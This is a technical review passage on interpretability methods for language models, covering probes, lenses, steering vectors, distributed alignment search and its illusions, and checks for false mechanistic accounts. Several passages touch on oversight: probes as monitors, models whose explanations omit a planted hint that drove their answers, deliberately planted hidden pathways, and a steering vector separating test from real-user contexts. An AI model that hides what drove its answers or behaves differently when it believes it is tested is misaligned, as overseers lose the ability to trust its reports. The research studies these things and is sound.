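A direct way to test whether a model needs some information is to delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, removed the directions the classifier had used, and trained another on what was left. They continued until a new classifier could hardly do better than always guessing the most common label. If W holds a classifier's weights, each round replaces an activation h with

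h′ = P·h, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W.

This makes W·h′ = 0, so the classifier can no longer tell the labels apart. For a single direction w, the edit subtracts ((w·h)/(w·w))·w from the activation. The researchers then passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how accurately it predicted words.

Deleting hundreds of directions harms a model's predictions whatever information those directions contain, so the control deletes the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly, because this version of the test included them in the input.

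| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
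| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the starts and ends of phrases from BERT's activations far better than guessing, which would be right about 59 percent of the time. But deleting this information slightly raised the model's accuracy. Part of speech clearly mattered, because deleting it did much more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting grammatical dependency caused the biggest drop in accuracy, but this result is the least informative, because the deletion removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions and the random control did almost as much damage.

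When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57 percent before any deletion. Deleting coarse part of speech reduced it to 33.3 percent, while deleting random directions reduced it to 54.6 percent. Deleting phrase starts reduced it by less than one point. This last result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

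They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the model (a rank correlation of 0.085). But with only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear counterexample shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information.

Later work has raised doubts about the deletion method itself. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise methods, which delete only what is needed to stop a linear classifier from separating the classes. In two of three cases, random deletions harmed the model more than the original method did, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. Neither newer method had this problem. The paper recommends trying mean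 projection first because it needs less computation than the other. It removes the directions that separate the class averages.

Two probes can also be about equally accurate but have different effects when used to edit a model's activations. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained several kinds of probe to separate true statements from false ones. Directions from a simple difference of means generalised about as well as those from other probes, such as logistic regression, but had a larger effect on the model's true-or-false output when the researchers shifted activations along them.

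*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke the direction of a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how well they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random features. The first group was chosen partly for its estimated effect on the output, so a larger effect was expected. The 6 percent figure is more informative because it measures the effect of ablating features that matter to the probe but not to the model's answer.

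A model can also give the wrong answer when the right one can be read from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to retrieve a value from a prompt with competing variables. When a model chose the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

### Steering where the lens finds nothing

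Research on function vectors has found the opposite disagreement, in which an intervention works although a lens finds nothing. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed these vectors for 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average on the same questions without examples. Nadaf then added the vector to the model's activations on new prompts without examples.

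In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens rarely ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. Nadaf had expected steering to fail in such cases. For country capitals on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, while the lens reached at most 0.056 at any layer.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, partly because 0.88 is the figure for the best of eight wordings of the question, and the average was 0.665. More importantly, the lens was applied to runs without steering, in which Llama named the right capital only 8 percent of the time, so there was probably not much of an answer to find. The experiment shows that a vector can start a computation whose result was not there before, but not that the model was already using information the lens could not read.

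Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, and on Llama it still found at most 7.8 percent of the capitals. This is more surprising, since at the last layer the logit lens is just the model's own next-token prediction. The difference in scoring may explain it. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the lens counted as a success only if it ranked the answer's first token highly as the next token. A reply beginning "the city of" could therefore count as a success for steering but not for the lens. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's score for the colours of objects from 0.012 to 0.918.

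The vectors themselves were unreadable too. Even some that steered with more than 90 percent accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf attributes this to the vectors containing an instruction ("name the capital") instead of an answer ("Paris"). That fits with their working best in early layers, often 10 to 20 layers before any answer became readable. A fairer test of readability would be whether a probe can tell that a prompt is asking for a capital.

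### Was the lens too weak?

An intermediate layer might contain the answer in a form that the logit lens misreads. To check for this, Nadaf fitted a correction for each layer,

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b,

which multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its own factor and adds an offset. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.) Of 14 gaps between steering and the lens, 13 remained. This test included more gaps than the main comparison, apparently because it scored a sentiment task differently.

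Nadaf calls the correction a tuned lens, but it is much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues introduced. On Llama 3.1 8B it has about 8,200 adjustable numbers per layer, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix. It was fitted to reproduce the final activation, using about 8,200 activations per layer, whereas the original was trained on millions of tokens to reproduce the model's predictions. Its main limitation is that it can stretch coordinates but not mix them. If a layer stored "Paris" in the first coordinate and the unembedding read it from the second, stretching would not help.

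This restriction weakens the negative result, because a limited decoder can fail for more reasons. Nadaf argues the opposite. Simple differences in scale and offset can't explain the gaps that remain, but a rotation could. Even a full tuned lens might not have closed them, because the model's output in these unsteered runs was usually wrong.

A follow-up with a more flexible probe closed five of the ten gaps in the main comparison. For Llama's capitals, this probe had the right answer in its top ten 39.6 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for a control trained on shuffled answers. Nadaf describes the other five gaps as invisible to every decoder tried, but the evidence for that is weak. Three of them concern the colours of objects, which have so few possible answers that even the control did very well. The probe also missed information that the logit lens could easily read. On the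 base version of Gemma 2 9B, the lens had the right capital in its top ten 93 percent of the time, and the probe never did. The probe probably failed because most capitals belong to only one country, so it had to produce answers it had not seen in training.

Claude provides a cleaner example of a model using information that a lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave it text broken into lines of similar length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When they asked Claude for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. This pattern held across 11 passages. When a lens does not show information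 that the model uses, an edit along the lens direction can also fail to change the model's behavior.

### Does the edit change what it is meant to change?

If an edit has no effect on the output, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have failed to change it. If the edit does have an effect, it may have changed something else as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with separate "validation" probes that played no part in the editing. For an edit that should turn a singular subject into a plural one, they define

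completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_target),

where P_after is what the validation probe reports after the edit, P_target is certainty that the subject is plural, and δ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Selectivity measures in a similar way how little the edit changed a property it should have left alone, such as the number of another noun in the sentence. They combine the two as

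reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64, and an edit that does nothing scores zero.

Canby and colleagues found that, for subject–verb agreement in BERT, deleting a property was far less reliable than swapping its value. No method was reliable at every layer, and the more reliable ones had bigger effects on the model's predictions. One plausible reason is that a subject is normally singular or plural, so a swap produces a state that is common in the model, while a deletion produces one that never normally occurs. The study covers a single older model and two binary properties, and its scores depend on the validation probes. Still, the results suggest trying a swap before concluding from a failed deletion that a model doesn't use a property.

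Validation needs a separate probe because an edit along a probe's own weights always changes that probe's score. Adding αw to an activation raises the score w·h + b by α|w|², whether or not the model uses w. *RAPTOR* (2026), which steers with probe directions, counts a success when the probe's probability goes above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, so its near-perfect success rates on this measure are not evidence of control over the model's behaviour. Some of the edits had strengths of up to 249, while the medians ranged from about 4 to 12. A separate test of the generated text is more relevant, and in that test *RAPTOR* controlled sentiment better than a rival method.

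CausalGym, a benchmark that Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in 2024, compares methods by how much their edits change the grammatical predictions of Pythia models. The best method found a direction by training directly on the effects of edits. It outperformed linear probes, as expected for a method that optimises what the benchmark measures, but the result confirms that a direction fitted to labels is seldom the most effective one for changing the output.

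In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They tried to make each model mention one of ten simple topics, such as yoga or coffee, while it continued open-ended prompts. To edit with a lens, they converted the activation h into token scores, raised the score for the topic word, and converted the scores back into an edited activation h′. They compared methods by the size of the edit relative to the activation, |h′ − h| / |h|.

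Every probe distinguished its topic perfectly in testing, yet edits based on probes had to be much larger than lens edits to work. Sparse autoencoders also needed large edits, partly because their feature labels were unreliable. When the text had to stay about as coherent as normal, edits succeeded roughly 50 percent of the time with the logit lens and roughly 60 percent with the tuned lens, better than almost every other method tested. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any edit.

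The test suited the lenses because it counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared, and a lens edit pushes the model towards that word. For broader goals, such as writing in French or adding religious references, no method consistently did well, and the logit lens could not be used for French. Bhalla and colleagues also found that sparse-autoencoder edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits for the same topic, even when both worked. A successful edit therefore doesn't identify the one direction in which the model represents a topic.

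### Why the best predictor can be a poor way to change the output

A small example shows how this can happen even when the probe picks up no false correlations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is higher by 1 on average for true statements than for false ones. The second is the same on average for both, but the two coordinates share most of their random variation, with a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1 each. A probe can use the second coordinate to subtract noise from the first. For equally common, normally distributed classes, the best linear probe has the weights

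w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false) ∝ (1, −0.9),

where Σ is the covariance matrix and the μs are the class averages. It is right 87 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the first coordinate alone.

An edit along w, however, changes the second coordinate almost as much as the first, although truth has no effect on the second. If the model uses the second coordinate for something else, such as the tone of its reply, the edit will disturb that too. The difference between the class averages is (1, 0), so an edit along it changes only the first coordinate. This may partly explain why difference-of-means directions worked better for Marks and Tegmark.

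*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), which calls the general problem a "predict/control discrepancy", describes another way it can arise. Attention copies information between positions, so each token may carry a transformed version of the token before it:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁.

If the model represents toxic words with a direction v, the next token's representation contains Av, a transformed version of v. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt, which could be a harmless word like "the", may therefore learn Av. Av predicts toxicity well because it indicates that the previous word was toxic. But adding Av to the model's activations changes the information they carry about the previous word, which need not have the same effect as adding v.

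Some overlap between concepts is also unavoidable. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes that editing one concept inevitably interferes with others, even if the researcher measures its direction perfectly. A reading is still correct despite some interference, as long as the classes stay on the right sides of the threshold. An edit, however, adds the interference to the activation, which later layers then process.

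Whether a model uses the information a probe can read also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. Apparently the model was still working out the count in the middle layers and no longer used it at those positions by the final layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a milder mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A one-dimensional probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, half the network, so it did not single out layer 5, where intervention had the strongest effect.

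### How much should a reading raise confidence in an intervention?

In Nadaf's results, the lens could read the answer in 61 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and steering worked in 58 of those 61 (95 percent). Steering also worked in 10 of the 11 combinations where the lens failed (91 percent). By a rough calculation, someone who thought steering had an even chance of working should therefore have raised that to only about 53 percent after learning that the lens could read the answer. The estimate is imprecise because steering failed in only four combinations. Also, the lens was used to look for answers, whereas the steering vectors supplied instructions.

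A reading is more informative when it concerns the same thing as the edit. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts with steering vectors for particular answer words, and found that steering worked best where a linear readout could already recover the answer. The reason is that the step from activation to token scores is roughly linear. If C stands for the final normalisation and unembedding, then

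C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d),

so adding a direction d raises the score of whatever word d decodes to. This explanation ignores the layers in between, and function vectors show what those layers can do with a direction that decodes to nothing recognisable. But it makes sense of the pattern in Claude, where concepts with strong lens readings were the easiest to swap.

On this evidence, high accuracy from a labelled probe should only slightly raise confidence that the model uses the information. In Bhalla and colleagues' study, every probe was perfectly accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish good edits from poor ones. A strong Jacobian-lens reading deserves more weight if the task requires the model to report the concept or reason with it. Swaps on two-step prompts worked 54 to 70 percent of the time, so better than even odds seem reasonable for similar prompts on similar models. The odds are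 much lower for tasks like continuing a passage in the same language, even when the word is plainly readable. A failed reading should lower confidence only a little, unless the same method has found comparable information at that layer.

A researcher who already has a direction can quickly test whether the model uses it, rather than rely on these odds. Running 100 prompts with and without a swap takes 200 forward passes, or about six seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier. Repeating the swapped runs with a random direction of the same size takes another three seconds and shows how much of the change any edit that large would have caused.

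## When can a successful intervention give a false account of the mechanism?

Editing an activation can produce the predicted answer even if the model doesn't normally store the variable there or use it to find the answer. This risk is greatest with methods that search for an edit that works.

### Distributed alignment search

The best-known of these methods is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher starts with a causal model, a simple algorithm that the language model may be following. For 17 + 25, the algorithm might add the units, store whether to carry a one, and then add the tens. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory behind DAS, compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact in complex ways.

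The carried one needn't correspond to a single neuron, so DAS looks for a subspace, a set of directions in the activation. The researcher runs a base prompt and a source prompt, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace:

h′ = h_base + R·Rᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. She then works out what her causal model predicts for the same swap. If the source prompt is 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry, so 17 + 25 should come out as 32 instead of 42. Gradient descent adjusts R until the language model gives the predicted answers, and leaves the language model's weights alone. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the language model and the causal model agree.

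Each training step takes two forward passes and a backward pass per pair. Training on 1,000 pairs ten times at one layer and position therefore takes about 30,000 of our 100-token units, or 16 minutes at the GPU speed assumed earlier.

In their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping sparse-autoencoder features, the vector's own coordinates (which they call neurons) and the whole vector. A learned mask chose which features or coordinates to swap. These are some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

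| Variable | Model | DAS | Autoencoder features | Coordinates | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 79 (96) | 48 (57) | 56 (76) | 43 (69) |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 78 (93) | 56 (66) | 57 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Position of the right answer, easy science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 47 (72) |
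| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (84) | 64 (70) | 63 (65) | 48 (64) |
| Carried one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (37) | 32 (46) | 33 (45) | 30 (36) |
| Carried one | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 41 (60) | 52 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS did best on most variables, while autoencoder features were generally no better than plain coordinates. DAS had an advantage because it builds its directions from the causal model's predictions, whereas the other methods can only choose among existing directions. No method reliably found the carried 1, and the Gemma results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry 1s at all, or may store the information non-linearly. The failure is reassuring in one respect, because DAS optimises for success and its successes would mean little if it never failed.

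### Waking a dormant pathway

DAS can nevertheless succeed in a part of the model that plays no real role in the task, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, a component's activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but later layers don't use it. They use only the second number, which is 0 on both prompts, so the component doesn't contribute to any difference in how the model treats them.

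Now suppose the researcher patches from the first prompt, with activation (1, 0), into the second, with activation (−1, 0), along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 on the diagonal, so the patch adds √2·v, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't take on either prompt, and the later layers respond to it. If their response moves the output in the right direction, the diagonal looks like where the model stores the difference between the prompts. Patching either coordinate alone or replacing the whole activation would have had no effect.

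MLP blocks have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons and compresses them into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on what the block writes. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the layer-8 block in the task about Mary and John. This block comes after the four heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and before the name movers that use it, but earlier patching had found that it contributes little. They also ran DAS on the residual stream at the same depth. Each patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name:

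| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, only the part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

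The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that does not affect the block's output, and replacing the whole block slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, which the researchers had found separately using gradients.

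Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the intervention's success didn't depend on anything the block had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers have contributed at a position passes through it.

The same effect may explain why edits to a model's factual knowledge can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that a standard weight edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembled an intervention along one direction. That intervention had almost no effect once they removed the part that doesn't affect the block's output.

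### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as real features of distributed representations. Their main argument concerns a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x.

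Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the true route. But the output ignores part of that direction too, since

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2),

and the first vector on the right contributes 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If x is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third value gives 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that keeping only the second vector gives 1.8, so the test would reject the true route.

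That figure depends on leaving the second vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as an ordinary patch along a direction requires, brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The test can't identify the illusory direction here with or without rescaling, and Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't a general definition of a false explanation. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP block's activations with the residual stream.

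Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. They consider a patch that flips 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three contributions of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the fact experiment was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work on others. This criticism applies less to the name experiment, because its test prompts had new names and sentence templates.

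The two teams hardly disagree about the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' runs, DAS flipped about 70 percent of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4 percent when applied to the MLP block, and they conclude that the block contains hardly any information about name position. The teams still disagree about how to interpret a direction that has an effect when the component containing it has none. The component might contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, since by their argument such directions should exist in almost every MLP block between two components that communicate. The random-weight result seems a good reason to side with them on claims about location, because if a random block can pass a test, a trained block's success is weak evidence of what it has learned.

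### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. Researchers can relax this assumption by using a more flexible map φ, such as an invertible neural network. They apply φ to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and use φ⁻¹ to return to the model's own activations. DAS is the special case in which φ is a rotation.

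Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Under these conditions, φ can work like a lookup table that identifies both inputs from their activations, works out the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that φ performs.

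The theorem does not establish whether such a map can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the task about Mary and John, and an algorithm with one variable that records the order of the names. A flexible map reached near-perfect accuracy on test data even for models with random weights. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm at every stage, including before training.

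Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model learned the task. This supports DAS in its usual form, but it doesn't remove the dilemma in the paper's title. If a model stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, while a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same argument about complex probes.

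As with probes, fitting the same map to a randomly initialised copy of the model exposes at least the worst cases, if the training data and test are also the same.

### Activations the model never produces

The patch in the two-number example created an activation, (0, 1), that neither prompt produces, although each of its values came from a real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that standard interventions often move activations outside their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others may produce the expected answer through a computation that never happens in ordinary use.

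It is hard to tell these cases apart in a real model, where nobody knows the right answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. A typical unit computed

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. They set b just above the largest value of u·x on any of their prompts, so the unit stayed at zero unless an intervention pushed the model further than usual. They could then switch the planted units off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

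Measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones does not reliably show whether an intervention's success is genuine. An edit can look ordinary where the researcher makes it and still have unusual effects later in the model. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), because those successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. Across both tasks and all the models, the AUROC of this measure never exceeded 0.62.

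Liu and Chen therefore check the later layers instead. They record the normal range of every later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. When planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, this check identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version improved most of these scores, but not all.

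Methods that optimise for success are especially likely to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that their check could detect, 81 to 100 percent of its successes in the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100 percent to less than 5 percent.

These percentages don't show how often DAS misleads researchers in practice, because Liu and Chen designed the pathways to affect the answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The result was more worrying in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the directions in which activations vary most. At the last token, about 30 percent of this restricted version's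 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are encouraging for ordinary patching, but checking each neuron's range could miss pathways that use unusual combinations of normal values.

### Several algorithms in one network

Even an intervention that uses only normal activations in the right component can fail to identify a unique algorithm. Méloux and colleagues (2025, cited by Sutter and colleagues) showed that many algorithms can be aligned to the same network.

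Suppose a network stores three numbers, (a, b, c), and outputs their sum in a single step. A researcher thinks it first computes a + b and then adds c. She tests this by patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source input (5, 1, 9) into a base input (2, 3, 4). If she is right, the network should output (5 + 1) + 4 = 10. The patch changes the stored numbers to (2.5, 3.5, 4), and the network outputs 10.

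Another researcher thinks that the network first computes b + c. He patches along (0, 1, 1)/√2 and predicts 2 + (1 + 9) = 12, and the network outputs 12. Both researchers would get perfect scores on every pair of inputs, even though the network never computes either sum as a separate step. No dormant pathway is involved, both maps are linear, and ordinary inputs could produce the patched activations.

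Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that we can't tell apart with the available evidence. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the example, we could tell the two accounts apart with evidence from a place where they disagree, such as a component that receives a + b without also receiving a and b separately. Without such evidence, we can say only that the network behaves as if it computed a + b, and equally as if it computed b + c.

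The easiest way to notice a false account is to fit a plausible alternative algorithm with the same method and the same amount of training. If the alternative fails, that is evidence for the original account over that alternative, but it doesn't rule out algorithms that nobody has thought of.

### Stating assumptions and possible refutations

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a practice from econometrics that would make false accounts of a mechanism easier to spot. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions the strategy depends on. They would then test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

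Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. These assumptions justify treating a patching result as evidence for a particular mechanism. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of them, because it only describes what happened under the intervention.

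Lin and Liu found no section on identification assumptions in the ten papers they examined, and they report none in a further 30. The second figure is weak evidence because the coders saw only those papers' abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, the argument for listing assumptions doesn't depend on how many papers omit them.

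The other proposal is to decide in advance what result would count against a claim. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks whether a model's explanation of its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. The prompts included a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when they explained their choice.

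Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the hint very accurately (R² of 0.95) and changed the model's explanation when edited. Its effect was larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry, a control that many studies would accept. A stricter control used the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels, so that the direction no longer represented the hint. This direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The evidence for the claim is therefore only the excess,

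specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled direction,

and Eftekharizadeh judged that this was not enough to establish that the explanation used the hint.

The rules also require the researcher to choose the layer before seeing which one gives the best intervention result, and to use the final test data only once. If the claim fails, she reports it as "not established", because the model might use the information in some other way. In a fourth model, one result passed the test, but the real and control edits turned out to differ in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the problem instead of changing the criterion afterwards.

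### What the checks cost

A researcher with one GPU could object that she can't afford all this. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that intervention evidence is expensive, since it can require many experiments and people to label the outputs. For the failures described here, though, the basic checks need little computing time. The table assumes 100 test pairs on our 8-billion-parameter model and a DAS fit of 30,000 units:

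| Possible failure | Cheapest useful check | Extra forward passes | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, then only the part of the direction that its output uses | 200 | 6 seconds | Two real signals that cancel can look like a dormant pathway |
| Overly flexible map | Fit the same map to a random copy of the model | About 30,000 | 16 minutes | A map can fail on the random copy and still be wrong about the trained model |
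| Activity outside the normal range | Record normal ranges on 1,000 prompts, then repeat the edits within them | 1,100 | 35 seconds | Unusual combinations of normal values |
| Several possible algorithms | Fit one serious rival | About 30,000 | 16 minutes | Every rival she didn't test |
| Effect not specific to the variable | Refit the direction with scrambled labels and repeat the edits | 100, if she saved the activations | 3 seconds | Differences in edit size, unless she measures them |

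All five take a little over half an hour of GPU time. A non-linear map would take longer to fit, and searching many layers would multiply the GPU time. The researcher will spend longer than that, because a good rival algorithm takes thought and may need new prompts. Writing down the assumptions might take an afternoon, though it could easily become a formality if nobody tests them.

The objection is stronger if the standard requires a researcher to rule out every alternative mechanism, which no researcher has the resources to do. But Lin and Liu ask only for a test of at least one assumption, and Eftekharizadeh treats passing a control as necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who reports only that an edit changes the output also doesn't need to test the rival algorithm.

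## In what order should a researcher with little compute use these methods?

Most of the experiments described so far take minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter model, but their prompts and labels can take days to prepare. A researcher with one GPU is therefore more likely to be limited by her own time than by GPU time. A good order lets her find out early, and with little preparation, if an idea is wrong.

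### Start from the claim

Detection, control and explanation need different evidence, so the researcher can stop at different points depending on which of them she wants.

If the researcher wants a detector, she can stop once her probe catches the right cases in unfamiliar data without too many false alarms. Patching would add no evidence that the probe detects those cases. In a guide to matching methods to safety applications, Barez and colleagues list probes as a promising way to monitor a model in use, a task for which they prioritise scalability and robustness. For audits, where the main worry is missing a problem, they list both probes and behavioural tests.

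If the researcher wants to control the model's behavior, she can skip the lens and the probe, build a steering vector from contrasting prompts, and test whether it works. She should compare the result with prompting, because a steering result is hard to assess without that baseline. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability methods should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

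Explanation needs the longest sequence, in which probes only supply the hypotheses for patching or steering to test, as Barez and colleagues advise.

### Simple methods first

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stresses how simple the steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Anthropic's researchers told the model in some prompts that it was in a test and in others that it was talking to a real user, then took the difference between its activations on the two sets.

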